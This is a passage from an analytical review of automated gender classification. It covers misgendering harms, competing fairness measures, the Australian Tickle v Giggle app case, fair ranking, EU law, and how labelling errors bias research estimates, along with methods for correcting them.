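People with a wrong label were more critical, with 37% lower odds of giving a more favourable answer on the first question and 68% lower odds on the second. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues conclude that learning of a wrong label causes this aversion. Their model accounts for sex and sexual orientation, but not for gender identity or expression. Non-binary people are far more likely to have a wrong label, and many may dislike a system with two labels whichever one it gives them. The wrong label could still add to that dislike, but the survey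 can't separate the two effects.

In their written answers, respondents mentioned privacy and surprise more than personal distress. Several described X's practice as an intrusion, and others hadn't known that X assigned a gender. Most of the examples of harm that the paper quotes come from people who weren't bothered themselves but imagined that a transgender user would be. These examples are better evidence of widespread sympathy than of how misgendered users feel.

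Keyes cites research in which misgendering by other people lowered self-esteem and made people feel more stigmatised. It is less certain that a program's mistakes have the same effect. The 2021 pilot's report cites interviews in which many transgender people expected misgendering by a program to be worse than by a person. As Keyes notes, the interviewers asked about the prospect of such systems, so the answers are predictions.

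The Instagram captions in the test by Scheuerman and colleagues make those predictions easy to believe. One trans woman complained that someone at a shop had called her "sir" after she had spent an hour getting ready, and three of the four services then labelled her male. The researchers also point out that a correct label could reassure someone. But these users never saw the labels, so the study couldn't record their reactions.

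Quaresmini and Zanotti propose letting users correct a program's output, much as a person who misgenders someone can apologise and use the right word next time. They accept that this won't help people who reject every label on offer. X's website lets users correct their gender label, but according to Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, its mobile app seemed to offer no way to see or change it. Researchers who run classifiers on strangers' profiles usually give those people no chance to object.

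### Can a face show gender?

Keyes argues that automatic gender inference rests on a mistake about gender. Keyes reviewed 58 papers on face recognition published between 1995 and 2017 and found that 95% treated gender as having only two categories, 72% as something a person can't change, and 60% as a matter of the body. In one paper, the developers suspected that a photo labeled "female" showed a man in a wig. They apparently didn't consider that the person might be a trans woman and the label correct.

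Keyes also reviewed 12 studies that had used such tools, almost all of them about behaviour on social networks. None mentioned transgender people or any limit in how the tools defined gender. Keyes objects that these researchers wanted to study social differences between women and men but used tools that look for physical ones. A person's physical traits usually match their social gender, but for transgender people they often don't.

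This objection is right if it means that a face doesn't determine a person's gender. Gender depends on how people identify, so a woman whom every program labels male is still a woman. Better images, better training data or a high confidence score can't change that.

Faces do carry some information about gender. In the Instagram test, the services matched the hashtag for about 98% of the people who tagged themselves #woman or #man.

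Quaresmini and Zanotti take a middle position, arguing that the outputs correspond at best to male and female sex, which developers wrongly call gender. The Instagram results, which they cite themselves, don't fit this well. A program that detected the sex recorded at birth would have labelled nearly all the trans women male and nearly all the trans men female. The four services instead labelled 87% of the trans women female and about 70% of the trans men male. They seem to have responded to appearance, which includes hair and make-up as well as features that hormone treatment can alter. Clarifai came closest to acknowledging this, calling its output "gender appearance" and using the labels "masculine" and "feminine".

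*Gender Classification and Bias Mitigation in Facial Images*, a 2020 paper, describes an attempt to make face classifiers more inclusive of LGBTQ people. The developers collected photos of people who identify as non-binary, and their system classified non-binary people with 91.97% accuracy, according to Biometric Update's *Research to improve facial biometrics-based gender classification LGBTQ inclusivity criticized*. Keyes criticised the work for defining people's gender without their consent, an objection that adding a third label doesn't answer.

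A program with a non-binary label could also apply it mostly to men and women. Suppose 100 of 10,000 users are non-binary, and the program labels 92% of them correctly but also labels 8% of everyone else non-binary. It would give the label to 92 non-binary users and 792 men and women, so it would be wrong for about nine in ten of the people who received it. The program could do better only if non-binary people looked distinctive, and Trans Safety Network (2026), an advocacy group, rejects the idea that they share an androgynous look.

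### Studies that need only perceived gender

Some studies don't require knowing anyone's gender identity. The Stack Overflow study, for example, examined bias among readers, so it required only the gender that readers perceive. Keyes's objection to reading identity from appearance doesn't undermine such a study, as long as the researchers describe their labels as perceived gender and don't draw conclusions about what women and men do.

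The argument that these programs measure perceived gender assumes that they label people as the relevant onlookers would, and this needs checking. IBM's service labelled a photo of a man in drag female, while Microsoft's labelled it male. Amazon's labelled a shirtless trans man with surgery scars female, while three other services labelled him male. If most onlookers would agree about these photos, at least one service got the perceived gender wrong in each case.

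Onlookers may also know more than the program does. Morgenroth, van der Toorn and colleagues (2023), in *Gender Nonconformity Leads to Identity Denial for Cisgender and Transgender Individuals*, had 376 British participants read a short profile of a woman called Jessica or a man called James. The person had either feminine or masculine traits and hobbies, and half the profiles said that he or she was transgender. Participants then decided, for example, which toilet, changing room and sports team the person should use. These are the shares who chose the wrong gender's option at least once:

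| Person in the profile | Traits and hobbies match gender | Traits and hobbies don't match |
|---|---|---|
| Cisgender | 9% | 16% |
| Transgender | 35% | 41% |

Mismatched hobbies had no significant effect in the main analysis, but the statement about being transgender had a large one. A program classifying these profiles by first name would have given them the same label with or without that statement. On a social network, people who see "trans woman" in a bio may likewise treat the user differently from people who see only her picture. Researchers therefore need to know what the audience saw before choosing which profile information to give the program.

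People may also treat someone in a way that doesn't match how they perceive them. About three-quarters of the participants who chose a wrong option did so at least once even though they believed the person would want a different one. A label for perceived gender, even an accurate one, wouldn't predict these choices.

In a second experiment, Morgenroth and colleagues varied hair and make-up, and participants misgendered both cisgender and transgender people whose appearance didn't conform to their gender. A classifier that labels a short-haired woman male may therefore be making the same mistake people make. This supports using the label to study how strangers treat her, but is also a reason not to use it to count her as a man.

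Perceived gender is enough for only a small part of what people use these programs for. Researchers who study how women and men behave on a social network need to know users' own gender, as do advertisers who want to reach women. Perceived gender also isn't enough to find transgender or non-binary users, so researchers who study these groups have to ask users or rely on what they say about themselves in their profiles.

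## When are unequal errors unfair, and to whom?

The harm a wrong label does depends on what somebody uses it for. A woman whom a platform labels male may see some odd advertisements, while a women-only app that makes the same mistake may lock her out. It also isn't obvious what equal treatment would be, since there are several reasonable definitions:

- **Equal recall.** The program labels the same share of women and men correctly.
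- **Equal precision.** A "female" label is right as often as a "male" one.
- **Calibration.** A score means the same thing for everyone. Of the users to whom the program gives an 80% probability of being a woman, 80% are women, whether their names are Chinese or German.

### Why the definitions conflict

Suppose a site has 800 men and 200 women, and a program labels 95% of each correctly. It makes 50 mistakes, 40 about men and ten about women. Recall is equal, but a "male" label is right 99% of the time and a "female" label only 83% of the time, because mistakes about the larger group swell the smaller one. The program could make the two labels equally reliable with the same number of mistakes, but most of the mistakes would then have to be about women:

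| | Equal recall | Equal precision |
|---|---|---|
| Men labelled female | 40 | 8 |
| Women labelled male | 10 | 42 |
| Recall, men | 95% | 99% |
| Recall, women | 95% | 79% |
| "Male" label is right | 99% | 95% |
| "Female" label is right | 83% | 95% |

The conflict doesn't depend on these numbers. If a program gets some labels right and has the same recall for both sexes, its two labels are equally reliable under the precision formula given earlier only if half the users are women or the program makes no mistakes.

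Calibrated probabilities don't guarantee equal error rates, either between women and men or between groups of names. Suppose the program gives 800 users a 4% probability of being a woman and another 200 users an 84% probability, and both figures are exactly right. The first group then includes 32 women and the second 168. If the program labels everyone above 50% female, it mislabels 16% of the women and 4% of the men. Its probabilities can also be calibrated for both Chinese and German names while it mislabels far more of the Chinese users, because many Chinese names in Latin letters leave the probability near 50%.

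Recall matters most to the people being labelled, precision matters most to whoever pays for the labels, and calibration matters most to someone who adds up the probabilities instead of labelling individuals. The operators of a women-only app have to consider both recall and precision, because low recall excludes women and low precision admits men.

### Advertising

There is hardly any direct evidence of how a wrong gender label affects people who see advertisements. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues write that misgendered users may get advertisements that don't suit them and that platforms may lose business, but their survey of X users didn't measure either effect. *Gendering algorithms in social media* (Fosch-Villaronga, Poulsen and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work suggesting that advertising tolerates classification errors well.

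The arithmetic supports this, at least for the advertiser. On the site with equal recall, a cosmetics brand that pays to reach the 230 users labelled female reaches 190 women and 40 men. Men make up about 17% of its audience, compared with 80% without targeting. The brand gains a lot from an imperfect label and has little reason to pay for a better one. Ten women miss a cosmetics advertisement, which is not a serious harm.

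Missing a job advertisement is worse, but a more accurate classifier might not help. If an employer shows a vacancy only to users labelled male, only the ten mislabelled women out of 200 see it. Better accuracy would hide it from more women, so the remedy here is to restrict targeting by gender.

### Admission by selfie: Tickle v Giggle

Giggle was an Australian social app for women, founded by Sall Grover. The Federal Court of Australia's trial judgment, *Tickle v Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd (No 2)* (2024), describes how the app checked new users. Each applicant uploaded a selfie, and software from Kairos classified the face as male or female, with a stated accuracy of 94%. Grover chose a setting below the software's maximum reliability so that it would reject fewer women with poor photos. She and two others also reviewed the selfies of people the software had admitted and blocked anyone who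 looked male to them.

Soon after the test version came out in February 2020, before the software was in place, Grover counted more than 5,000 applicants whom she judged to be male. If 5,000 men and 1,000 women apply and the software is right about 94% of each, it admits 940 women and 300 men, and rejects 60 women. Nearly a quarter of the new users are then men. A more lenient setting admits more of the rejected women, but also more men.

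The human check could remove men whom the software had admitted, but it didn't cover women whom the software had turned away. These women saw a message telling them to try again, and Giggle received no notification. They could send an email, but Grover testified that Giggle sometimes received hundreds or thousands of emails from "males" and that staff routinely deleted them or left them unread. A woman's complaint could easily have got lost among them.

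Roxanne Tickle is a transgender woman whose Queensland birth certificate records her sex as female. She uploaded a selfie in February 2021, and the software admitted her. Months later, probably in September, Grover looked at the selfie, took Tickle for a man and blocked her. Grover didn't remember doing it, but testified that "I would have seen the photo and just gone, Male, and blocked". Tickle emailed for help, signing herself "Roxy", and Grover apologised and offered to look into it. Grover then looked up the selfie, again took Tickle for a man, and blocked her phone number.

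The software's only decision about Tickle was therefore to let her in. Because the setting was lenient, that doesn't show that it confidently classified her as a woman. People made all the decisions against her, adopting a policy of excluding transgender women, blocking her account and refusing to restore it.

In August 2024, the trial judge found that Giggle and Grover had indirectly discriminated against Tickle by requiring her to look like a cisgender woman in the selfie. Under Australia's Sex Discrimination Act, indirect discrimination means imposing a condition that disadvantages people of one gender identity. The judge rejected the claim of direct discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of their gender identity, since nobody had proved that Grover knew Tickle was transgender. He awarded Tickle A$10,000.

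Both sides appealed. On 15 May 2026, in *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle*, three judges of the Federal Court of Australia ruled that Giggle had directly discriminated against Tickle both by excluding her and by refusing to readmit her, and raised the award to A$20,000. Grover didn't need to know that Tickle was transgender for this to be discrimination, because the Act's definition of gender identity includes gender-related appearance. Giggle argued that it had treated Tickle as it would treat anyone who looked male. The judges instead compared her with a cisgender woman who wanted to join, whom Giggle would have accepted. They also held that the Act's exception for measures that promote equality between men and women is no defence to a claim of gender identity discrimination.

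Giggle then asked the High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, for permission to appeal again. The court refused on 10 September, according to its record of *Giggle for Girls Pty Ltd v Tickle* (2026). Law and Religion Australia's *Routine name check of transgender person unlawful* (2026), a blog page whose author disagrees with the outcome, reports that the court saw "no reason to doubt" how the appeal judges had read the exception. The refusal sets no precedent. The appeal ruling binds single judges of the Federal Court and the federal courts below it, but state courts may decline to follow it.

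The case doesn't settle what happens when software alone turns a woman away. The appeal judges relied on Giggle's policy of excluding transgender women, so an app that welcomes them but whose classifier misgenders some of them would be in a different position. The trial judge's reasoning about indirect discrimination fits that situation better, and the app's operator could then argue that the photo check was reasonable. Giggle raised that defence too late for the appeal judges to consider. The effect on users could still be large, since the face-analysis services in the Instagram test misclassified trans women far more often than other women.

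The judges also did not outlaw women-only apps in general. They noted that nobody had relied on the Act's general exemptions, one of which covers services that can be provided only to one sex.

### Fair ranking with guessed labels

A recruiter who searches a site for candidates mostly looks at the top of the results. Fair ranking programs reorder the results so that women, for example, appear near the top in proportion to their numbers. These programs need each candidate's gender, which many sites don't collect.

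Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021), in *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, tested how fair ranking performs when it relies on guesses about gender. They used a method LinkedIn had developed for its recruiter search. If a group makes up a share p of the candidates, the method puts at least pk of that group's members, rounded down, among the first k places, for every k. With 20% women, the first ten places must include at least two women. Within that limit, the method ranks candidates by score as far as possible.

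A single wrong label can leave the top ten with fewer women than the rule requires. If a man in the top ten is labelled female, he counts as one of the two required women, so the program has to include only one woman. A woman labelled male doesn't count towards the two, so the program won't move her up to meet the rule.

Ghosh and colleagues used three real rankings: 3,251 chess players by rating, 3,308 startup founders by money raised, and 1,115 equestrian athletes by rating. The people on the lists had stated their own gender, and paid workers judged their race from photos. The researchers reranked each list with these labels as a benchmark, then with labels inferred from names or photos. Genderize.io supplied the gender labels from names, and DeepFace, a face-analysis program, supplied those from photos.

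They then measured how well each group's share of the top places matched its share of the whole list, and how much attention its members would get. They assumed that first place gets 1.5% of a reader's attention and each place below gets 1.5% less than the one above it, so place 47 gets about half as much as first place.

For the chess players, the rankings based on inferred labels were much less fair than the benchmark. With one combination of name tools, the ranking was even less fair than the original. The tools labelled some high-scoring Asian men as women, so the program, which was meant to help women, raised the actual women by less than it should have, and they got less attention than in the original ranking.

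The equestrian rankings came closer to the benchmark on average, but there were problems for particular groups. Most of the tools confused Asian men with white men, so Asian men stayed too low in the rankings. Some white women got the label "Asian man", and the program moved them up so far that white women became over-represented. Among the founders, whose original ranking was already fairly balanced, Hispanic men still lost out because everyone the tools labelled as a Hispanic man was white or Asian.

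Ghosh and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't use inferred labels in fair ranking programs unless the labels are extremely accurate. That is good advice for rankings by race and gender together, but the experiment doesn't show how accurate gender labels alone would have to be. The program balanced combined groups such as "Asian women", so a mistake about race could distort the ranking even when the gender was right. Errors would probably have had less effect on a ranking that balanced only men and women, particularly if the list had few names that are hard for the tools to classify.

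A program could use the probabilities instead of firm labels, but Ghosh and colleagues point out that its rankings would then be fair only on average. They think this might be acceptable for online dating but not for hiring, where a single unfair ranking can keep someone from getting a job. They also suggest asking people for their gender.

### What European law requires

Several European Union laws deal with inferred gender, but none bans it outright. Under Article 16 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can require an organisation to correct inaccurate personal data about them without undue delay. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues consider it unclear whether inferences count as personal data, but the GDPR's definition covers "any information relating to" an identifiable person, which seems broad enough to include a gender label attached to an account.

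The EU's Court of Justice applied Article 16 to gender in the Deldits case in March 2025. It held that an authority must correct a wrong entry about someone's gender identity in a public register and can't insist on proof of surgery. The case concerned a Hungarian asylum register, so it doesn't directly decide what a social media company must do about a wrong guess. To correct a guess, users may also have to disclose their gender to a company they never wanted to tell. People can't request a correction if they don't know that the label exists, which is likely when a researcher has assigned it. EU countries may also exempt research from this right.

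The GDPR gives extra protection to data about matters such as health, religion and sexual orientation, but not to data about gender. The Digital Services Act bans platforms from targeting advertisements by profiling that uses those protected kinds of data, so the ban doesn't cover targeting by gender. Users can still object under the GDPR to profiling for direct marketing, and the company must then stop.

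Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems, which choose and order what users see, and any options for changing those parameters. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues read this as requiring platforms to disclose how they infer gender. The article doesn't mention gender, though, and a platform could probably comply by listing inferred gender among its criteria without explaining how it infers it. Article 38 may help users more, because it requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling. A user who chooses that version should get a feed that the gender label doesn't affect, although the platform doesn't have to delete the label.

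The EU's AI Act regulates "biometric categorisation", which means sorting people by physical or behavioural data, so it covers classifiers that use faces but not those that use only names. The Act's preamble gives sex as an example of a category people might be sorted into. The Act bans biometric categorisation used to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation, but it doesn't ban inferring gender from a profile photo.

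Inferring gender from profile photos may count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, which would bring duties such as testing for bias and providing human oversight. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes biometric categorisation by "sensitive or protected attributes". Gender is a protected attribute in discrimination law, but the Act's preamble refers only to the characteristics that get extra protection under the GDPR, so it is unclear whether the listing covers gender. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, so the starting date needs checking in the current text. The Act also requires organisations that use biometric categorisation to tell the people exposed to it, with exceptions for law enforcement.

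### Inferring gender to find discrimination

The best argument for inferring gender is that checking whether a system treats women worse requires knowing who the women are. *Auditing for Demographic Bias in Opaque Rankings* (2026), for example, presents a method for testing whether a ranking depends on gender or race after accounting for relevant qualifications. The method needs each person's gender or race as an input.

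Removing gender from a system's data doesn't remove the problem either, because the system can infer gender from other information. *Gendering algorithms in social media* cites a study that predicted gender with 93% accuracy from about 250 Facebook likes. A platform could therefore favour men without storing anybody's gender, and an auditor without gender labels would find this hard to notice. For a similar reason, the AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems process even specially protected data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

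Individual labels also matter less in an audit than in an admission check, because the auditor compares groups and a woman with a wrong label doesn't lose anything directly. But wrong labels can hide the discrimination that the auditor is looking for. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) deals with audits of this kind. Suppose the site with 95% recall shows a job advertisement to 60% of its men and 40% of its women. The users labelled male include a few women, which lowers the measured rate for men slightly, and those labelled female include 40 men, which raises the measured rate for women to about 43%. The auditor therefore measures a gap of about 16 points instead of 20.

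The measured gap can almost vanish for people whose names reveal little about their gender. For the most ambiguous Chinese names in the test by Pipal and colleagues, even the best possible guesses would be right for only about 55% of people. With equal numbers of men and women and labels this inaccurate, a true gap of 20 points would be measured as about two. An auditor might conclude that the platform treats Chinese women fairly, even though the labels can't show whether it does. Non-binary people wouldn't appear in the results.

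Another objection to inference is that it lacks consent. Keyes objected that the face classifier with a non-binary label defines people's gender without asking them, and this applies to a well-meaning audit too. Once an organisation has the labels, it can also use them for something else, such as advertising. The EU's Court of Justice took a strict view of a related practice in January 2025, when it ruled that a French rail company didn't need to make customers choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" to sell them a ticket.

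On balance, inferring gender is easiest to justify for an audit that reports only group results and deletes the labels afterwards, provided the auditor knows how accurate the labels are for each group. It is much harder to justify when the label is used to decide how someone is ranked or whether they are admitted. An organisation that deals with its users directly can ask them their gender and let them decline to answer. Some audits, like the Stack Overflow study, need only perceived gender. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of Airbnb, which uses perceived demographics to look for discrimination by hosts.

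## How do the errors distort research findings, and can they be corrected?

Most researchers who infer gender want to know about groups, such as what share of a campaign's participants are women, or whether women get fewer replies than men. Some wrong labels cancel out in these figures, so a program that mislabels many people can still give nearly the right answer. Other errors add up, and researchers can't tell from a program's accuracy which will happen.

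### Counting women

Suppose women's true share of the users is p, and the program has a recall of s for women and t for men. The users it labels female are the women it reads correctly plus the men it misreads, so

observed share of women = ps + (1 − p)(1 − t).

On a site with 200 women and 800 men, a program that correctly identifies 93% of women and 98% of men labels 186 women and 16 men as female. The measured share of women is 20.2%, close to the true 20%, because the 14 women it misses and the 16 men it mislabels nearly cancel out. But about 8% of the users labelled female are men, which matters when researchers study what these users do.

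The count is this good only because women happen to be about a fifth of the users. The same program does worse on other sites:

| Women's true share | Observed share | Men among users labelled female |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.6% | 29% |
| 20% | 20.2% | 8% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 2% |
| 80% | 74.8% | 0.5% |

At these recall rates, the mistakes cancel out only when women are 22% of users. Otherwise, the program's estimate is closer to 22% than the true share is, so it also understates change. If women's share rose from 20% to 50%, the program would show a rise of 27 percentage points instead of 30.

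A researcher who knows both recalls can solve the equation for the true share:

p = (observed share + t − 1) / (s + t − 1).

For the first site, this gives (0.202 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.93 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.182 / 0.91, or 20%. The correction is reliable only if the recalls come from similar users and the program is reasonably accurate. For the photo classifier in the engineering campaign, with reconstructed recalls of 68% and 40%, the denominator is only about 0.08, so an error of one percentage point in the observed share would move the corrected share by about 12 points.

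The correction is also very sensitive to the men's error rate when women are rare. Vasarhelyi and Vedres (2021), in *Gender Typicality of Behavior Predicts Success on Creative Platforms*, inferred the gender of GitHub users from names and email addresses. Of the users with a gender label, 11.87% were labelled female, but the share was 5.49% among those with at least ten recorded actions. If the program had the recalls in the example above, the true share of women among these active users would be 3.8%, and about a third of those labelled female would be men. If it mislabelled 5% of men instead of 2%, the true share would be about 0.6%. The researchers checked 200 users with each label by hand, but that sample is too small to estimate the men's error rate precisely enough to choose between these figures.

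### Comparing women with men

Wrong labels also shrink differences between women and men, as in the audit of job advertisements. If 40% of the women and 30% of the men on the site with 200 women and 800 men get a reply to their posts, the reply rate is 39.2% for users labelled female and 30.2% for those labelled male. The measured gap is then 9 points instead of the true 10.

If the mistakes have nothing to do with replies, the general rule is

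observed gap = true gap × (precision for women + precision for men − 1).

Here the precisions are 92.1% and 98.2%, which gives a factor of 0.90. The factor depends on the share of users who are women as well as on the program. On a site where 5% of users are women, the same recalls give a factor of 0.71, and the gap appears to be 7 points.

The factor also differs between groups of names, which can produce a false finding. In the survey by Lockhart and colleagues, Genderize.io misclassified 43% of Chinese women and 13% of Chinese men. With equal numbers of each, a gap of 10 points between Chinese women and men would look like 4.8 points. At the tool's overall error rates, the same gap would look like 9.2 points. A researcher could therefore conclude that gender matters about half as much among Chinese scholars as among scholars overall, even if it matters equally in both groups. Lockhart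 and colleagues warn of this problem when discussing a study that found journals accept fewer manuscripts from authors with East Asian names. Extending that study to discrimination against women would mix up the two kinds of bias for the same reason.

TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) point out in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* that in a simple linear regression with one explanatory variable, random mistakes can only hide an effect. With several variables, or in a logistic regression, they can also exaggerate effects. Many researchers overlook this and believe that any effect they find despite random mistakes must be real.

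In an invented example, half of a site's designers are women, but only 10% of its programmers are. Women get a reply 40% of the time and men 50%, whatever their profession. If the classifier correctly labels 93% of women and 98% of men, the designers labelled female get a reply 40.2% of the time and the programmers labelled female 41.6%. Women seem to do slightly better as programmers only because 16% of the programmers labelled female are men. In a large sample, this difference would be statistically significant.

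The same mechanism could affect the main result of Vasarhelyi and Vedres. They trained a program to predict users' inferred gender from their behaviour, and called its output "femaleness". They put femaleness and inferred gender into the same regressions, for GitHub and for Behance, a site for graphic artists. On both sites, users who behaved in a more typically female way had fewer followers and less success, while inferred gender had no significant effect in the main models. If being a woman does lower success, wrong labels would weaken the measured effect of gender and, because femaleness is correlated with gender, shift part of that effect to femaleness. Behaviour would then look more important than it is. Nobody knows whether this happened, and the study didn't correct for it. Company accounts add to the problem. They made up 45 of the accounts checked on Behance, about 11%, but the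 dataset had a male or female label for every account.

### When misread women differ from other women

The discussion so far has assumed that women misclassified as men are otherwise similar to other women. This may not hold for a program that classifies photos, since it may misclassify women with short hair more often, and they may differ from women with long hair in age, profession or interests.

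Suppose a site has 500 men and 500 women, and 100 of the women have short hair. The program labels 60 of these 100 male and makes no other mistakes, so its accuracy is 94%. The researcher wants to know whether women post about engineering more often than men, 20% of whom do. The result depends on what the short-haired women do:

| Long-haired women who post | Short-haired women who post | True gap | Observed gap |
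|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 10 points | 8.9 points |
| 30% | 20% | 8 points | 9.1 points |
| 30% | 50% | 14 points | 8.6 points |
| 18% | 40% | 2.4 points | −2.1 points |

In the first row, the gap shrinks by the usual factor. In the second, short-haired women post about as much as men, so misclassifying them exaggerates the gap. In the third, the program counts the women who post most as men, which removes more than a third of the gap. In the last row, the researcher concludes that men post more than women, when women actually post more.

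*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of machine-labelled data, calls a result a Type S error when the true and machine labels both give a significant effect but with opposite signs. In a Type M error, the effect is significant and has the right sign but the wrong size. High accuracy doesn't rule out either. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) says that labels with 95% accuracy can produce "arbitrary bias" if the mistakes are related to what the researcher is studying. That is too strong when the researcher is estimating the share of users who do something, because a share must be between 0% and 100%, which limits the bias. The bias can still be severe when few users are women, since even a program with 95% accuracy may then be wrong about many of the users it labels female.

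When gender is the outcome, as in a study of which hashtags attract more women, *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) states that a linear regression is unbiased only if the errors average zero for every combination of the explanatory variables. A program doesn't meet this condition even if its recall for each gender is the same on every hashtag. For example, a program that correctly classifies 93% of women and 98% of men overcounts women by 0.2 percentage points on a hashtag where they are 20% of users and undercounts them by 2.5 points where they are half.

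TeBlunthuis and colleagues show the effect in real data, though not for gender. They took 448,000 news site comments that people had labelled as toxic or not and ran them through Perspective, a commercial program that detects toxic comments. Perspective was 92% accurate, but it was more likely to wrongly label a comment toxic if the writer mentioned their race or ethnicity. When the analysis used Perspective's labels, comments with more likes appeared slightly less toxic after adjusting for other factors, but there was no detectable relationship when it used the human labels.

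Few researchers deal with the problem. TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies that used trained classifiers to label text. Of these, 85% reported a measure such as precision or recall, 19% said wrong labels might introduce measurement error, and one study corrected for that error.

### Who took part in the engineering campaign?

The most puzzling result in the engineering study is the drop in the share of men between the hand-labelled sample and the final totals. Karbasian and colleagues labelled 804 people by hand, of whom 44% were men. They trained their classifier on these users and the hand-labelled organisations, then applied it to the rest of the campaign. The final totals were 2,222 men and 6,362 women, so men were 26% of the people. If these totals include the hand-labelled users, as they seem to, men were 24% of the people the classifier labelled.

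Chance can't explain the difference. If men were really 26% of participants, a random sample of 804 people would almost never include more than about 31% men.

The classifier's measured errors don't explain the gap between 44% and 24% either. Its reconstructed recalls were about 85% for women and 75% for men. If men had been 44% of the remaining people, it would have labelled about 41% of them male. With the same recall for women, it would have reached 24% only if it had correctly identified just 35% of the men. Correcting the observed 24% with the measured recalls widens the gap, because it lowers the estimated share of men to about 15%. These estimates leave out confusion between people and organisations, but that would have to affect men and women very differently to close a gap of this size.

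The hand-labelled users may not have been typical of the campaign, and the researchers don't explain how they chose them. Organisations made up 44% of the hand-labelled accounts and about 34% of the others, and 19 of the 25 accounts that other users interacted with most were organisations. The researchers may therefore have labelled prominent accounts first, and prominent accounts may include more men.

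The classifier may also have done worse on new users than in the test. When a profile had no working picture, for example, the program filled in the average picture scores of the hand-labelled users. This would matter more if pictures were missing more often among the new users, but the paper doesn't report how often they were missing.

Men's true share could therefore be 15%, 44% or something in between. Karbasian and colleagues describe their totals as not completely accurate but good enough to give a sense of who took part. The totals probably do show that women outnumbered men, since women were the majority in both sets of labels, but not by how much.

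Labelling errors also cast doubt on comparisons of how often each group was retweeted. Tweets from users labelled female got 5.3 retweets on average, and those from users labelled male got 2.8. If men were only 15% of the remaining people, about 45% of the users labelled male were women, and the true difference could be twice as large. This assumes that tweets by women mislabelled as men were as popular as other women's tweets, which nobody checked.

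A small random sample would have settled most of this. If Karbasian and colleagues had hand-labelled a random 300 of the remaining accounts, about 200 would have belonged to people. The estimated share of men would have had a margin of error of six or seven points, small enough to distinguish 15% from 44%.

### Probabilities and stricter thresholds

One remedy that needs no new data is to keep the program's probabilities instead of turning them into gender labels. Lockhart and colleagues recommend this for estimating totals, and it works if the probabilities are accurate for the users under study.

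Probabilities can make a comparison worse if the researcher uses them carelessly. Suppose half the users have names that are 90% female and half have names that are 10% female, and that women again get replies 40% of the time and men 30%. The first half then get replies 39% of the time and the second half 31%, so labeling each user with the more likely gender shows a gap of 8 points. If the researcher instead counts each user partly as a woman and partly as a man, in proportion to the probability, women's average is 0.9 × 39% + 0.1 × 31% = 38.2%, men's is 31.8%, and the gap shrinks to 6.4 points. It is better to measure how the reply rate changes with the probability that a user is female. The rate rises by 8 points as the probability rises by 0.8, which gives the correct gap of 8 / 0.8 = 10 points. This still assumes that women with mostly male names get as many replies as other women.

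Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, compared models' probabilities with their labels on real data. Three language models classified news sentences, online comments and reports of protests, and the researchers used these classifications as outcomes in regressions. Without correction, probabilities gave more accurate results than labels in only five of nine comparisons. When the researchers corrected the results with a sample of human labels, probabilities were better in all nine. They reduced the typical error by 3% to 21% with one correction method and by 1% to 4% with another, so probabilities are worth keeping, but researchers still need trusted labels.

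A stricter threshold reduces the shrinkage by raising precision. With both precisions at 98.5%, a true gap of 10 points is measured as 9.7. But a strict threshold leaves out people with unclear names or photos, and it didn't remove the large differences between groups in the survey of scholars.

### Population weighting with M3

Wang and colleagues built M3 to address a different problem, the fact that Twitter users aren't representative of the population. In Britain, for example, they are more likely than other people to be young and male. A researcher who knows how many residents each kind of user represents can weight the users accordingly and get a better picture of the country.

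To estimate these weights, the researchers collected 3.2 million Twitter accounts from 30 European countries, inferred each user's location, gender and age group, and compared the counts with the 2011 census. In the simplest version with both gender and age, the population of a region is a weighted sum:

population = sum over groups of (Twitter users in the group / share of the group who are on Twitter).

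A regression finds the shares that fit the census best. The researchers then left out one region at a time and predicted its population:

| Information used | Average error |
|---|---|
| Number of Twitter users only | 88% |
| Gender or age alone | About 60% |
| Gender and age together | 54% |
| Gender and age together, with census counts for each group | 33% |

The last model also used logarithms, so its improvement may not be due entirely to the extra census data. When the researchers left out a whole country, the model's error rose to 81%, so the weights don't transfer well to countries without census data.

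This method corrects for differences in who joins Twitter but not for errors in inferred gender. Its population predictions may still be accurate despite some of these errors. Suppose each woman on Twitter stands for ten residents and each man for five, and M3 labels 10% of the women male in every region. The regression can still predict the total population correctly by giving each user labelled female a weight of about 10.6 and each user labelled male a weight of five. But the weight of 10.6 no longer shows what share of women are on Twitter, and the predictions become less accurate if M3 mislabels a larger share of women in some regions than in others.

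Weighting by inferred gender can also improve an average. On the site with 200 women and 800 men, 32% of users get a reply, but the figure would be 35% in a population with equal numbers of each. Weighting the labelled groups equally gives 34.7%, so the wrong labels cause little error here. They would cause more if the women mislabelled as men got replies at a different rate from other women.

### Correcting a count with a random sample

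The most reliable remedy is a validation sample, a random subset of the users whose gender the researcher finds out some other way. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a simple formula for averages and shares:

corrected share = share labelled female among all users − (share labelled female in the sample − true share of women in the sample).

Suppose the program labels 20.2% of 10,000 users female. The researcher then asks a random 500 further users for their gender, and 104 say they are women. The program labels 101 of the 500 female because it misses nine of the women and wrongly includes six men. It therefore undercounts women by 3 in 500, or 0.6 percentage points, so the corrected share for the 10,000 users is 20.8%.

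The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of the mistakes / n + variance of the labels / N),

where n is the size of the sample and N the number of other users. A mistake counts as +1 if the program adds a woman and −1 if it misses one. With 3% of labels wrong, the variance of the mistakes is about 0.03, and the margin comes to 1.7 points. The 500 answers alone would give a margin of 3.5 points, and it would take about 2,100 of them to match the combined method.

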